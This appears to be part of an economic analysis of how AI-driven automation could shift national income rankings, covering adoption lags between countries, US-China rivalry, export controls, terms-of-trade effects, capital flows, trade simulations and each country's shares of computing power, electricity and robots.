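In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate all the work that people do today, and their annual growth rises from 2 per cent to 18 per cent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's model. Low- and middle-income countries other than China get the same boost ten years later. By year 25, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. On Latham-Proença's settings, it would still rise from $4,200 to roughly $22,000, compared with about $108,000 if they had adopted AI immediately. After that, income grows at the same rate on both paths, so the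 ratio between them stays constant.

The result depends heavily on how much work machines take over. If they take over only half, growth in the leading economies reaches 7.7 per cent, and a ten-year delay leaves a country with a little over half the income it could have had. The ten-year lag is a judgement. The slowest countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poor countries also use new technology less intensively.

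A faster transition should also shorten the lag. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three, the leading economies would finish automating in 5 years rather than 15, and poor countries would be just over 3 years behind rather than 10. A country that adopted immediately would then be 1.7 times as rich as if it had adopted late, rather than five times. Latham-Proença accepts that a very fast transition is therefore hard to reconcile with a very long lag. But cheaper machines would not be enough to shorten the lag if a country's power grid and ports still took as long to build.

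A more serious problem is that many countries never finish adopting a technology, so they do not follow the leader's path a fixed number of years later. Britain's income per head was around five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now, and much of the world still lacks dependable electricity. In Latham-Proença's model, a country that automated only three-quarters of the work would grow by about 12 per cent a year. The leaders would grow by 18 per cent, doubling their lead about every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted. Latham-Proença acknowledges that the boost could be smaller in poor countries as well as later. However, historical lags come from technologies with ordinary returns, and a country might try much harder to get robots that double its output than it once tried to get tractors.

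### What delay is plausible between rich rivals?

A ten-year lag in Africa would have little effect on which economy is largest. Latham-Proença counts China among the leading economies, so the scenario assumes that the two biggest rivals automate together. We can still use the formula to see what it would take for one of them to fall behind. The table gives the lag for several cost disadvantages. The number in brackets is the factor by which the leader's economy eventually grows relative to the follower's, if full automation adds 16 percentage points to yearly growth in both.

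| Follower's cost disadvantage | Machine costs halve every 3 years | Machine costs halve every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1 year (1.2) | 4 months (1.05) |
| 2-fold | 3 years (1.6) | 1 year (1.2) |
| 10-fold | 10 years (5) | 3.3 years (1.7) |

With 16 extra percentage points of growth, the United States would need a lead of about two years to pass China at PPP. If machine costs halve every three years, machines would have to be about 1.6 times as expensive, relative to labour, in China as in America to produce that lead. China would need a lead of 2.6 years to pass the United States at market exchange rates, so machines would have to be about 1.8 times as expensive, relative to labour, in America as in China.

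It isn't obvious whether the United States or China would adopt the technology first. Lower wages in China weaken the incentive to automate, but Chinese firms can buy cheap machinery from domestic suppliers and are already automating their factories quickly. The American advantage is clearer in computing than in robots, so the order could differ by industry.

Comin and Mestieri's trend implies a gap of only three years between when Western countries and all others start using a technology invented in 1983. Two rivals near the technological frontier should start closer together than that, although one could still use AI much more intensively. A lag of between a few months and three years therefore seems reasonable for the United States and China, and the country with the best AI models will not necessarily be ahead in adoption.

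### Who uses AI now?

Use of generative AI already differs greatly among rich countries. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each quarter. The first-quarter figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from InfoQuest's Thai-language summary (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), two news reports on Microsoft's September update.

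| Share of working-age people using AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

(IT之家 repeats the first-quarter figure for the Emirates. The higher one also appears in البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).)

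The United States remains 21st in AI usage, with less than half the rate of the United Arab Emirates, although Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the country as the world leader in AI innovation. Inventing a technology in a country evidently does not make people there use it sooner.

The gap in AI usage between the Global North and the Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio hardly changed, rising from about 1.75 times as high in the North to 1.78 times. The South is more than a year behind, because it has still not reached the North's level of early 2025.

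Some of the difference reflects internet access, which about 90 per cent of people have in the North and 66 per cent in the South. Even among people who are online, roughly 31 per cent use AI in the North and 23 per cent in the South. Language also matters. Microsoft attributes much of the recent rise in Asia to better performance in local languages, and the share of South Koreans who use AI grew by 43 per cent in less than a year.

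These figures are estimates. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains that Microsoft starts with activity on its own products, then adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much they use phones instead. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that some countries are assigned a regional average because they have too little data of their own, and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The figures are therefore less reliable for China, the country that matters most in a comparison with the United States.

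A larger problem is that the measure counts people, not the work that AI does. A student who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who runs ten AI agents all day, and an automated warehouse might add no users. The number of users and the amount of work can grow at very different rates. The worldwide share of people using AI rose from 15.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 17.8 per cent in early 2026. According to Microsoft's own data from GitHub, its platform for sharing computer code, the number of code changes that AI agents helped to submit rose from 83,000 a month in May 2025 to 2.3 million a month in March 2026, a 28-fold increase.

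Code changes are not output either, and many may be trivial. But growth depends on how much productive work AI does, which can rise enormously while the number of users barely changes. The ranking shows that Americans are not especially likely to use AI, but not whether American firms get less work out of it than firms in Singapore or China.

### Did invention or adoption decide earlier contests?

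Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption mattered more than invention in past shifts among the great powers. He emphasises general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which take decades to raise productivity across many industries, whereas the usual account holds that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. In his account, the countries that gain most train large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to many different workplaces.

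Ding's best example is the United States overtaking Britain in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the stronger chemical industry and much of the best science, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to the next, helped by engineering schools that taught many people practical skills. Similarly, France had excellent scientists and inventors during the first Industrial Revolution, but Britain took the lead with its wide supply of skilled mechanics.

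In the 1980s, Japanese companies led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected Japan's economy to overtake America's. It did not, and Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computers across American industry and the larger number of Americans trained in software.

Three cases cannot settle the question, because each has other explanations. Population growth contributed much to the American rise, and Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990. Still, the cases suggest that having the best laboratories does not guarantee the fastest growth. If one country developed AGI six months before its rival but took ten years to put it to work throughout its economy, while the rival took eight, the rival would finish a year and a half earlier.

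AGI could weaken Ding's mechanism, though. A shortage of engineers limited adoption in earlier revolutions, but an AI that can do all cognitive work could also do the engineering. A firm in a country with few specialists could then rent AI engineers by the hour. Adoption would instead be limited by machines, electricity and permission to reorganise, and a country good at training engineers does not necessarily have more of those.

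Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and organisations to keep limiting how quickly AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. New methods can arrive within months, but hospitals and banks must then test products, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor, and gained little until they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

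Early use of AI was shallow. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The electricity example is less persuasive for AI that can do a whole job, as a remote worker would. An office does not need to learn how to use a remote worker the way a factory had to learn how to use a motor, and new firms built around AI could take customers from slower adopters. The 28-fold rise in agents' code changes suggests that adoption can be very fast when work is digital and mistakes are easy to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for medicine, construction and government, where rules and physical equipment change slowly.

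Slow diffusion would also make a lead in AI models less important. If the leading country needed decades to put AI to use across its economy, a rival a few months behind in research could start at almost the same time. The ranking would then depend on small differences, added up over many years, in how quickly each country reorganised its economy, as it did in the cases Ding describes.

### Could a leader stop the spread?

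A country that wanted to keep its lead could try to deny the technology to others. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI at Forethought, argues that this would take a large coordinated effort because technology spreads in many ways. Companies want to sell to foreign customers, researchers publish and change employers, engineers take products apart, and spies steal designs. Closing one route does little if the others stay open, and a government would have to overrule many of its own businesses to close them all.

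Kokotajlo replies that other countries may not copy technology faster just because the leader develops it faster. If copying still takes a year when the leader's yearly progress rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the leader's advantage grows tenfold, even if nobody tries to stop the technology from spreading. To keep the advantage from growing, followers would have to copy in about five weeks.

But the follower would have AI too. Even an AI slightly worse than the leader's could read the leader's research, analyse its products and repeat its experiments, so copying should speed up along with invention. This argument is most convincing for software and designs, and less so for chip factories and power stations, which a follower must build even if it has complete plans. Kokotajlo's point therefore applies mainly to the physical part of an AI boom, which would also account for most of the growth in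 Binder's calculations. Even there, a constant delay gives the leader only the gain that the delay formula already includes.

Software is especially hard to contain when its developers give it away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then keep running and modifying the model, whatever the developer or its government later decides. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading closed ones. A country that can download these models can begin using advanced AI without having its own AI laboratory.

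A country does need chips to run AI, and these are easier to control because few companies can make the most advanced ones and each chip has to be physically delivered. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Such controls limit how many copies of an AI a rival can run, even if they do not stop it from having good AI. In an economy where AI agents do much of the work, limiting the number of copies is close to limiting the size of the workforce.

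Latham-Proença's formula gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay. Suppose export controls make computing four times as expensive for a rival. If the cost of having AI do a given task halves every year, the rival is two years behind. With 20 extra points of growth, that would be enough for the United States to pass China at PPP. If the cost halves every four months, the delay is only eight months. Controls therefore delay the rival less when AI improves faster, although each month of delay then matters more. They also give the rival a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually reduce the cost difference.

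In 2026 the United States restricted the export of a frontier model, in addition to its restrictions on chips. Restrictions on models mostly affect countries that would otherwise have paid for access, many of them allies. A rival with capable developers loses less, since it can use domestic models that are only months behind. To delay the rival's whole economy by years, the leader would probably also have to limit the rival's supply of computing power and machinery.

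## Would trade and investment spread the gains?

A country can benefit from an AI boom abroad without using the same technology. It can buy cheaper goods from the booming economy, sell it machines and materials, and invest in its companies. But trade and investment can also draw capital out of the country, push down the prices of its exports and send profits to the booming economy.

### Why fast growth makes exports cheaper

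A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If Brazil sells coffee and buys tractors, its terms of trade improve when it needs fewer sacks of coffee to pay for a tractor.

Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, argue that changes in the terms of trade stop fast-growing countries from pulling away forever. In their model, each country makes its own kinds of goods. A country that builds machines faster than others produces more of its goods and has to cut prices to sell them. Lower prices make additional machines less profitable, so its investment slows. Its trading partners get cheaper imports and relatively better prices for their exports, so investing there becomes more attractive. In the long run, all countries grow at the same rate, and those that save more are richer by a constant proportion.

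How far prices fall depends on the elasticity of export demand, which is roughly the percentage by which foreign purchases rise when a country cuts its prices by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate it at 2.6 for a whole economy. In their model, the price of one country's goods relative to another's is then

**relative price = (relative production)^(−1/2.6)**

Suppose two equally large economies each spend 70 per cent of their income on things made at home for home use and 30 per cent on a mix of traded goods from both countries. One country then doubles its production while the other's stays the same. The price of its goods falls by 23 per cent relative to the other country's, so its output is worth only 1.53 times as much at market prices. Its people can buy more than 1.53 times as much as people in the other country, because most of what they buy is made at home and has also become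 cheaper.

| Ratio of physical production | Ratio of GDPs at market exchange rates | Ratio of real incomes | Real income gain in the country that stood still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 19% |

Trade therefore narrows the gap in real income somewhat and the gap in GDP at market exchange rates a great deal. The slower country gains without producing more, but its gain is small compared with the leader's.

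This lengthens the overtaking times. If China grew by 20 per cent a year and the United States by 3, China would pass the United States at market exchange rates in 2.7 years with prices unchanged, but in 4.4 years with an elasticity of 2.6. If the United States were the fast-growing country, it would pass China at PPP in 2.3 years instead of 2.0. The delay is smaller because PPP comparisons follow real income more closely. Estimates of the elasticity for single industries mostly lie between 2 and 10. China's overtaking time at market rates would be 5.4 years with an elasticity of 2 and 3.0 years with an elasticity of 10.

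The price effect would be weaker still if the leader made new things. Between 1965 and 1985, countries that grew faster did not generally suffer worse terms of trade. Acemoglu and Ventura found an effect only after they isolated the growth of countries that were catching up by accumulating capital. Each extra percentage point of such growth was associated with a 0.6-point worsening in the terms of trade. They attribute the difference to technology, because a country that learns to make more kinds of goods can spread its capital across them without making any one too plentiful. An AI leader that invented new medicines might therefore not have to cut prices at all, whereas making ten times as much steel would drive down the price of steel.

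The long-run effect of trade is also too slow to prevent a sudden change of rank. On Acemoglu and Ventura's figures, changes in the terms of trade close about 1.1 per cent of the gap between a country and its long-run position each year, so closing half of it takes about 60 years. If the whole world grew by 20 per cent a year, closing half the gap would still take about 21 years by their formula, far longer than the head starts that matter here.

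The United States also trades less, relative to GDP, than most countries. Exports are only about 11 per cent of its GDP and 17 per cent of China's, according to the data in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). A leader that exports little loses little real income when its export prices fall.

### Capital could move to the leader

Investors put their money where it earns most, which during an AI boom might be the leading country. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an earlier IMF paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), models a rich region and a poor one. "Robots", meaning any machines or software that can replace workers, become twice as productive in both regions at the same time.

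The rich region still gains more, because its high wages give firms a stronger reason to replace workers. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 3, firms that pay twice the wage use eight times as many robots per worker. GDP in the rich region eventually rises by 39 per cent. The rich region borrows from the poor one to pay for the robots and the buildings and equipment that go with them. Savers in the poor region now earn more by lending abroad than by investing at home, and the region's GDP falls for a time.

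People in the poor region are not necessarily worse off, because they earn interest on what they lent and in the long run consume more than the region produces. When Alonso and colleagues block capital flows between regions in their model, the poor region avoids the fall in GDP but loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. Foreign investment can therefore spread income while concentrating production, and a GDP ranking measures only production.

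In this model, the rich region starts with 15 times the GDP per head of the poor one, so the model describes the United States and a low-income country better than the United States and China. But a similar effect could arise between rivals if machines could do all work in one country and not yet in the other, because returns on investment would then differ even if wages did not.

In the simple growth formula for an automated economy, a country that reinvests half of its output and has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output grows by 11.7 per cent a year. The world outside the United States produces about $95 trillion a year and invests roughly a quarter of it, or $24 trillion. If a quarter of that investment went to the United States instead, the country would receive about $6 trillion, equal to 18 per cent of its GDP. This would raise American growth from 11.7 per cent to almost 18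 per cent a year, while other countries would lose a quarter of their investment.

An inflow of that size would have to arrive as goods. American imports would have to more than double, and foreign factories might not be able to supply that much equipment. The inflow would also matter less as the American economy outgrew those of its lenders. If foreigners kept paying for about a quarter of new investment, they would eventually own about a quarter of the country's capital. If capital earned nearly all income, they would then receive about a quarter of American income.

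Economists disagree even about which way capital would flow. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, AI moderately improves the American balance of payments, meaning the United States borrows less from abroad than it otherwise would. American investment rises, but AI also makes services such as health care and education cheaper, and the dollar loses value in real terms. The weaker dollar raises exports by more than the extra investment raises imports. This result is for a productivity gain of a few per cent over ten years. With full automation, returns on new machines would be so high that they should attract foreign savings much more strongly.

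A weaker dollar would also hold back the United States in the ranking at market exchange rates, even as its economy produced more.

### Which exports would lose value?

Cheap goods from the leader help countries that buy them but hurt countries that export the same goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) worry most about developing countries, whose exports rely on cheap labour or natural resources. AI could reduce the world's need for both, and as export prices fell, some of these countries could become poorer in absolute terms.

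In their model of a resource exporter, advanced countries combine skilled labour with imported raw materials, and the exporters of raw materials receive a fixed share of the value of world output. If that share is 10 per cent, and AI halves it to 5 per cent while raising world output by half, the exporters' income falls by a quarter.

Alonso and colleagues find a similar result for labour. In an extended version of their model, the poor region makes only goods that need many unskilled workers. Robots can do that work, so the goods become cheap, and the region's GDP can fall permanently.

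When some people gain and others lose within one country, its government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no such system exists between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

These losses would widen the gap between rich and poor countries more than the gap between the two largest economies. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has moved far enough beyond cheap labour to be among the winners. Some resource exporters might not lose either, because an economy that built factories and power stations very quickly would need far more copper and other minerals. Their prices could rise even if each machine used less of them.

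### Who would earn the profits?

Unlike GDP, gross national income (GNI) includes profits and interest that a country's residents earn abroad and leaves out what foreigners earn inside the country. The two figures are close for most large economies, but AI could widen the gap.

Suppose a German factory adds $100 million a year to German GDP, and an American company's AI would double this before any fee for the AI. If the factory pays $80 million a year for the AI, which runs in American data centres, German GDP rises by only $20 million because the fee counts as an import. American GDP rises by up to $80 million. If the American company instead buys the factory and charges it nothing for the AI, German GDP rises by the full $100 million, and the profits count towards American national income but not American GDP. The factory makes the same goods in both cases. Multinational companies have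 some choice between such arrangements, and often choose for tax reasons.

How much the AI company can charge depends on competition. Forethought's discussion of this case suggests that a single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains. If several AI companies competed, the German firms that supplied the factory and the workers might keep most of the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz expect information technology to favour a few "superstar" firms that serve the whole world from a few powerful countries.

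So far, competition has limited what AI companies can charge. A customer will not pay more for a leading model than the extra value it provides over the best open-weight model, which is only months behind. But a lead of months could be valuable if AI improved very quickly, and a firm that had built its whole business around one supplier might find it hard to switch.

Fees for AI could be large enough to change the ranking. If American companies collected fees equal to a tenth of the rest of the world's output, they would receive about $9.5 trillion a year. With world output unchanged, this would raise the American share of world GDP at market exchange rates from 25.5 to 33 per cent, even if the country made no more physical goods.

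### What trade models predict for modest AI

Three recent sets of simulations estimate how trade would distribute the gains from AI. All three concern AI that helps with some work rather than doing all of it.

The most detailed study, *AI Meets Trade* by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), covers 76 countries with 45 industries in each. It first adapts Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity to each industry, using a larger gain (30 per cent) on the tasks that AI can help with and a separate adoption forecast for each country. It then feeds these gains into a model of world trade in which prices fall, customers change suppliers and workers change industries.

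Cerutti and colleagues use an IMF model of the world economy. It has only three broad sectors, but it includes investment, interest rates and exchange rates, which Filippucci and colleagues mostly leave out. Cerutti and colleagues assume AI raises American productivity by either 1.5 or 4.3 per cent over ten years, and scale the gain for each other region by how much of its work AI can affect and how well prepared it is to use AI.

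The third set comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) compares scenarios in which poorer countries catch up digitally to different degrees. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) describe the report's model, in which AI services take over tasks from workers and also make trade cheaper, for instance by translating documents.

| Simulation | What it measures | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
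|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues, central scenario | Real income per head after ten years, OECD countries | about 10% | about 1% |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high-productivity case | GDP after ten years | 5.4% (United States) | 2.2% (a group of mostly low-income countries) |
| WTO, no digital catch-up | Income by 2040 | 14% (high-income countries) | 8% (low-income countries) |

In all three, rich countries gain more. They have more finance, software and professional services, where AI helps most, and their firms are better prepared to adopt it.

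Filippucci and colleagues also test whether a country could benefit from cheaper imports without using AI itself. They run the model once for each country, assuming that every country except that one uses AI. The median OECD country gains only 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year, or about 0.3 per cent over the decade. Its imports become cheaper, but its firms lose customers to foreign competitors, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Britain and Israel lose an especially large amount of business because they export the financial and computer services that AI improves most. So do commodity exporters such as Norway, whose customers can easily switch to another seller.

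This result is compatible with Acemoglu and Ventura's argument, though more pessimistic than that argument might suggest. In the two-country example, the country whose production stayed the same gained about a twentieth as much as the one that doubled its production. In Filippucci and colleagues' model, a non-adopter gains roughly a thirtieth as much as the most successful adopters. In both, a country gains much less from cheap imports than it would from using the technology.

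Adoption also matters most in the WTO scenarios. If low-income countries improve their digital infrastructure, their gain rises from 8 to 11 per cent, just below the 12 per cent in richer countries. If they also adopt AI widely, it rises to 15 per cent. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, by contrast, halving poorer countries' productivity gains, as export controls might, lowers their GDP by about 1 per cent after ten years and hardly affects the advanced economies or China.

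None of these results would change which economy is largest. In Cerutti and colleagues' high-productivity case, Chinese GDP rises by 3.5 per cent and American GDP by 5.4 per cent, so the United States gains a little under 2 per cent on China over a decade. At present growth rates, China makes up that much in about ten months. Filippucci and colleagues estimate similar gains for China and the United States, between 0.4 and about 1 percentage point a year depending on the scenario, although the Chinese figure assumes rapid adoption. The estimates for China differ partly because Cerutti and colleagues tie the gains to office-type jobs, of which China has fewer. They acknowledge that robots could make AI more useful in Chinese factories than their method allows for.

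*Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040, and world GDP by 12 to 13 per cent. It attributes the growth in trade to lower trading costs, sales of AI services across borders and fast productivity growth in industries that export a lot. Trade would be about a fifth larger relative to output, so changes in export prices would affect national incomes more than they do now.

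### How full automation would change the results

Multiplying these results by ten or twenty would not show the effects of AGI, because neither model fully accounts for how capital moves between countries or who owns AI companies. Filippucci and colleagues keep each industry's capital where it is and then add a standard allowance for investment. They also leave out the companies that produce AI and those companies' profits. Cerutti and colleagues do model investment and international lending, but in their model foreigners cannot own companies. In a fully automated economy, growth would come mainly from reinvestment and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, so the movement of capital and the ownership of AI companies would affect national incomes far more than import prices would.

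In the WTO simulations, even modest AI raises the return on capital by about 14 percentage points relative to wages. If machines could do all work, cheap labour would no longer attract factories. Countries would instead compete through cheap energy, minerals, permission to build and the machinery they already had.

The elasticity of demand would also matter more. Economists estimate it from events such as tariff changes, which move prices by a few per cent, and nobody knows whether it would be the same if one country's output rose tenfold. Cerutti and colleagues use 1.5 for most goods. At that value, a country that doubled its production relative to a rival would raise its relative GDP at market exchange rates by only 26 per cent. They use 0.6 for goods and services that rely heavily on AI, because buyers cannot quickly change suppliers. At 0.6, doubling the supply would cut its total market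 value by 37 per cent. Acemoglu and Ventura assume that the elasticity is not below 1, because a country could otherwise become poorer by producing more.

If companies in the leading AI country competed hard to sell something that soon became plentiful, foreign customers would receive much of the benefit, while the country's GDP at market rates might hardly rise. A monopolist would avoid this by selling less at a higher price. Competition among AI companies could therefore do more than trade policy to spread the gains.

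A leader could also trade less. If its machines could make most things at home, it would have little need to sell abroad at falling prices. Giving up trade early would be expensive for any bloc trying to outgrow the rest of the world, but the cost would fall as its own industry made more of what it needed.

### Would the factories stay abroad?

Tom Davidson argues in a Forethought post that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if the United States had a big lead in AI. AI would supply plenty of thinking, but factories, machines and manual labor would still be scarce, and most of them are in other countries. American AI would therefore direct workers in German factories, for example, to build better machines, including robots. Each generation of robots would build the next in the same place, so production would stay spread around the world.

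At market prices, the United States produces only about a sixth of the world's output from farming, mining, transport and ordinary manufacturing, and China produces about a fifth, according to the figures that Cerutti and colleagues use. An American company that wanted to build robots quickly would have to use foreign factories or wait for new ones at home.

Production is less certain to stay there. Manual labor stops being scarce once robots can do it. Existing factories matter less with every doubling of the capital stock, and after three doublings at least seven-eighths of all capital is new. On Binder's figures for electricity at today's operating hours, three doublings take less than eight years. Because robots are easy to ship, investors could put the new machines wherever energy, land and permits were easiest to get.

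Small differences in growth would also add up. Suppose the United States starts with one-sixth of this production. If its output doubled every year and output elsewhere doubled every two years, it would produce half of the total in less than five years. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires the rest of the world to grow about as fast as the United States, which requires American companies to keep selling their best AI abroad. He expects them to, partly because banning these sales might drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

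Davidson also leaves open whether American companies would buy most of the factories. If they did, production could stay in Germany while most of the income went to Americans.

### Who gained from the boom of 2026?

The current boom in data-centre construction is a small test of these arguments. American companies lead in AI but import most of the computers in their data centres, so the boom has raised production in the countries that make them. Taiwan and South Korea account for 62 per cent of the net trade in computing hardware for AI, according to the IMF's October figures, reported in *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS.

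The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026, after 8.8 per cent in 2025. Its 2026 growth would be more than 8 percentage points faster than that of the United States, a wider gap than China averaged while it was catching up with America. South Korean growth should rise from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent, because demand for chips outweighs the damage from the war in the Middle East. Vietnam should grow by 8.4 per cent and Malaysia by 5.2 per cent, although AI is only one of the reasons. By comparison, Furman estimates that the AI boom has added only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth.

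Higher prices explain much of the exporters' gains. The value of trade in AI hardware has risen very quickly relative to world GDP, and the IMF attributes this to higher prices rather than larger volumes. Taiwan's terms of trade tend to improve when chip prices rise, so its people can buy more from abroad than its output growth suggests. The leader's demand has enriched the countries that sell what it lacks, which is broadly consistent with Acemoglu and Ventura's argument.

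However, scarcity may not last. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to fall to 4.3 per cent in 2027, and it considers a sharp drop in AI investment one of the main risks to the world economy. Countries that import energy and sell nothing to the AI industry have gained little from the boom and now pay more for oil.

The boom also supports only part of Davidson's argument. Foreign factories got the orders, as he would expect, and Taiwan earned money from the sales. But the machines went mainly to countries that were already ahead in AI. The United States and China have built 57 per cent of the world's new data centres since 2024.

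## Which countries could rise or fall in the ranking?

Fast AI-driven growth would need computing power, electricity, factories, robots and the money to build more of them. No country leads in all of these. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs nine times as many industrial robots. Which of the two gained more would depend on whether growth came mainly from cognitive work or from machines building more machines.

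| | Share of world GDP | Share of AI computing power | Electricity (terawatt-hours a year) | Share of world manufacturing | Industrial robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 72% | 4,400 | 17% | 38,500 |
| China | 16.8% | 10% | 10,000 | 28% | 354,000 |
| European Union | 17.8% | under 5% | 2,700 | 16% | about 60,000 |
| India | 3.2% | small | 2,000 | 3% | 10,500 |
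| Japan | 3.4% | small | 1,000 | 5% | 36,200 |
| South Korea and Taiwan | 2.6% | small | 900 | 4% | 30,000 (South Korea only) |
| Gulf states | 2.0% | small | 800 | under 2% | – |

The GDP shares are the IMF's October figures at market exchange rates. The Gulf states are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. The computing shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and, for the EU, from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note by the bank MUFG. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The electricity and manufacturing figures are rounded, date from about 2024, and show only rough proportions.

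### Computing power favours the United States

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. If the number of AI workers a country could run depended only on its chips, the United States could run about seven times as many as China, although its GDP is only one and a half times as large.

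China's share of AI computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that China had 15 per cent of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing power at the end of that year. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds because much of the country's computing is hidden from outsiders.

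Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China's total would then be about 2 million, or 12 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The gap in investment is even wider. *US vs China*, an anonymous web page, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China. Investment also increases the quantity of AI more reliably than its quality. The same page shows the best American model leading the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 three years earlier. China therefore has good AI but can run far fewer copies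 of it than the United States can.

If growth came mainly from cognitive work such as software, finance and research, the United States would start well ahead, and AI would strengthen its position as the largest economy at market exchange rates. But it would have to keep adding chips to hold its lead in computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, about 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the past year, so a country that could suddenly buy or make as many chips as the United States would catch up within a few years.

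China cannot do that yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

The American lead also depends on a foreign company, Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies.

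### Factories and electricity favour China

If growth came from robots building factories, China would start with the larger industrial base. It installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of those. Forethought thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it came to lead in AI, especially if superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) required building a massive amount of new industry.

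Electricity may matter most, because it grows slowly in Binder's model of an automated economy. The United States would have to multiply its generation by about 2.3 to match China's present output, which would take between four and five years on Binder's schedule for a full-speed build-out. China adds roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Germany uses. American electricity demand was nearly flat for more than a decade and now grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year, or about 100 terawatt-hours.

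Much of China's electricity already goes to homes and old heavy industry, so not all of the difference is available for robots. Still, a country with plenty of power and too few chips may be in a better position than one that has the chips but lacks power, if it can learn to make chips itself. Chips and robots are only a small part of total output in Binder's automated economy, but without good chips a robot is only a conventional machine that engineers have to program for each task.

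China has fewer robots per factory worker than South Korea, Germany, Japan or the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counts 1,220 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in South Korea, 449 in Germany, 446 in Japan and 166 in China. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number of robots in Chinese factories at about 2 million, which implies roughly 120 million factory workers. To match South Korea's level, China would need almost 15 million robots in total, three times as many as the whole world has. China therefore has much more work to automate, and its new five-year plan makes robots a priority.

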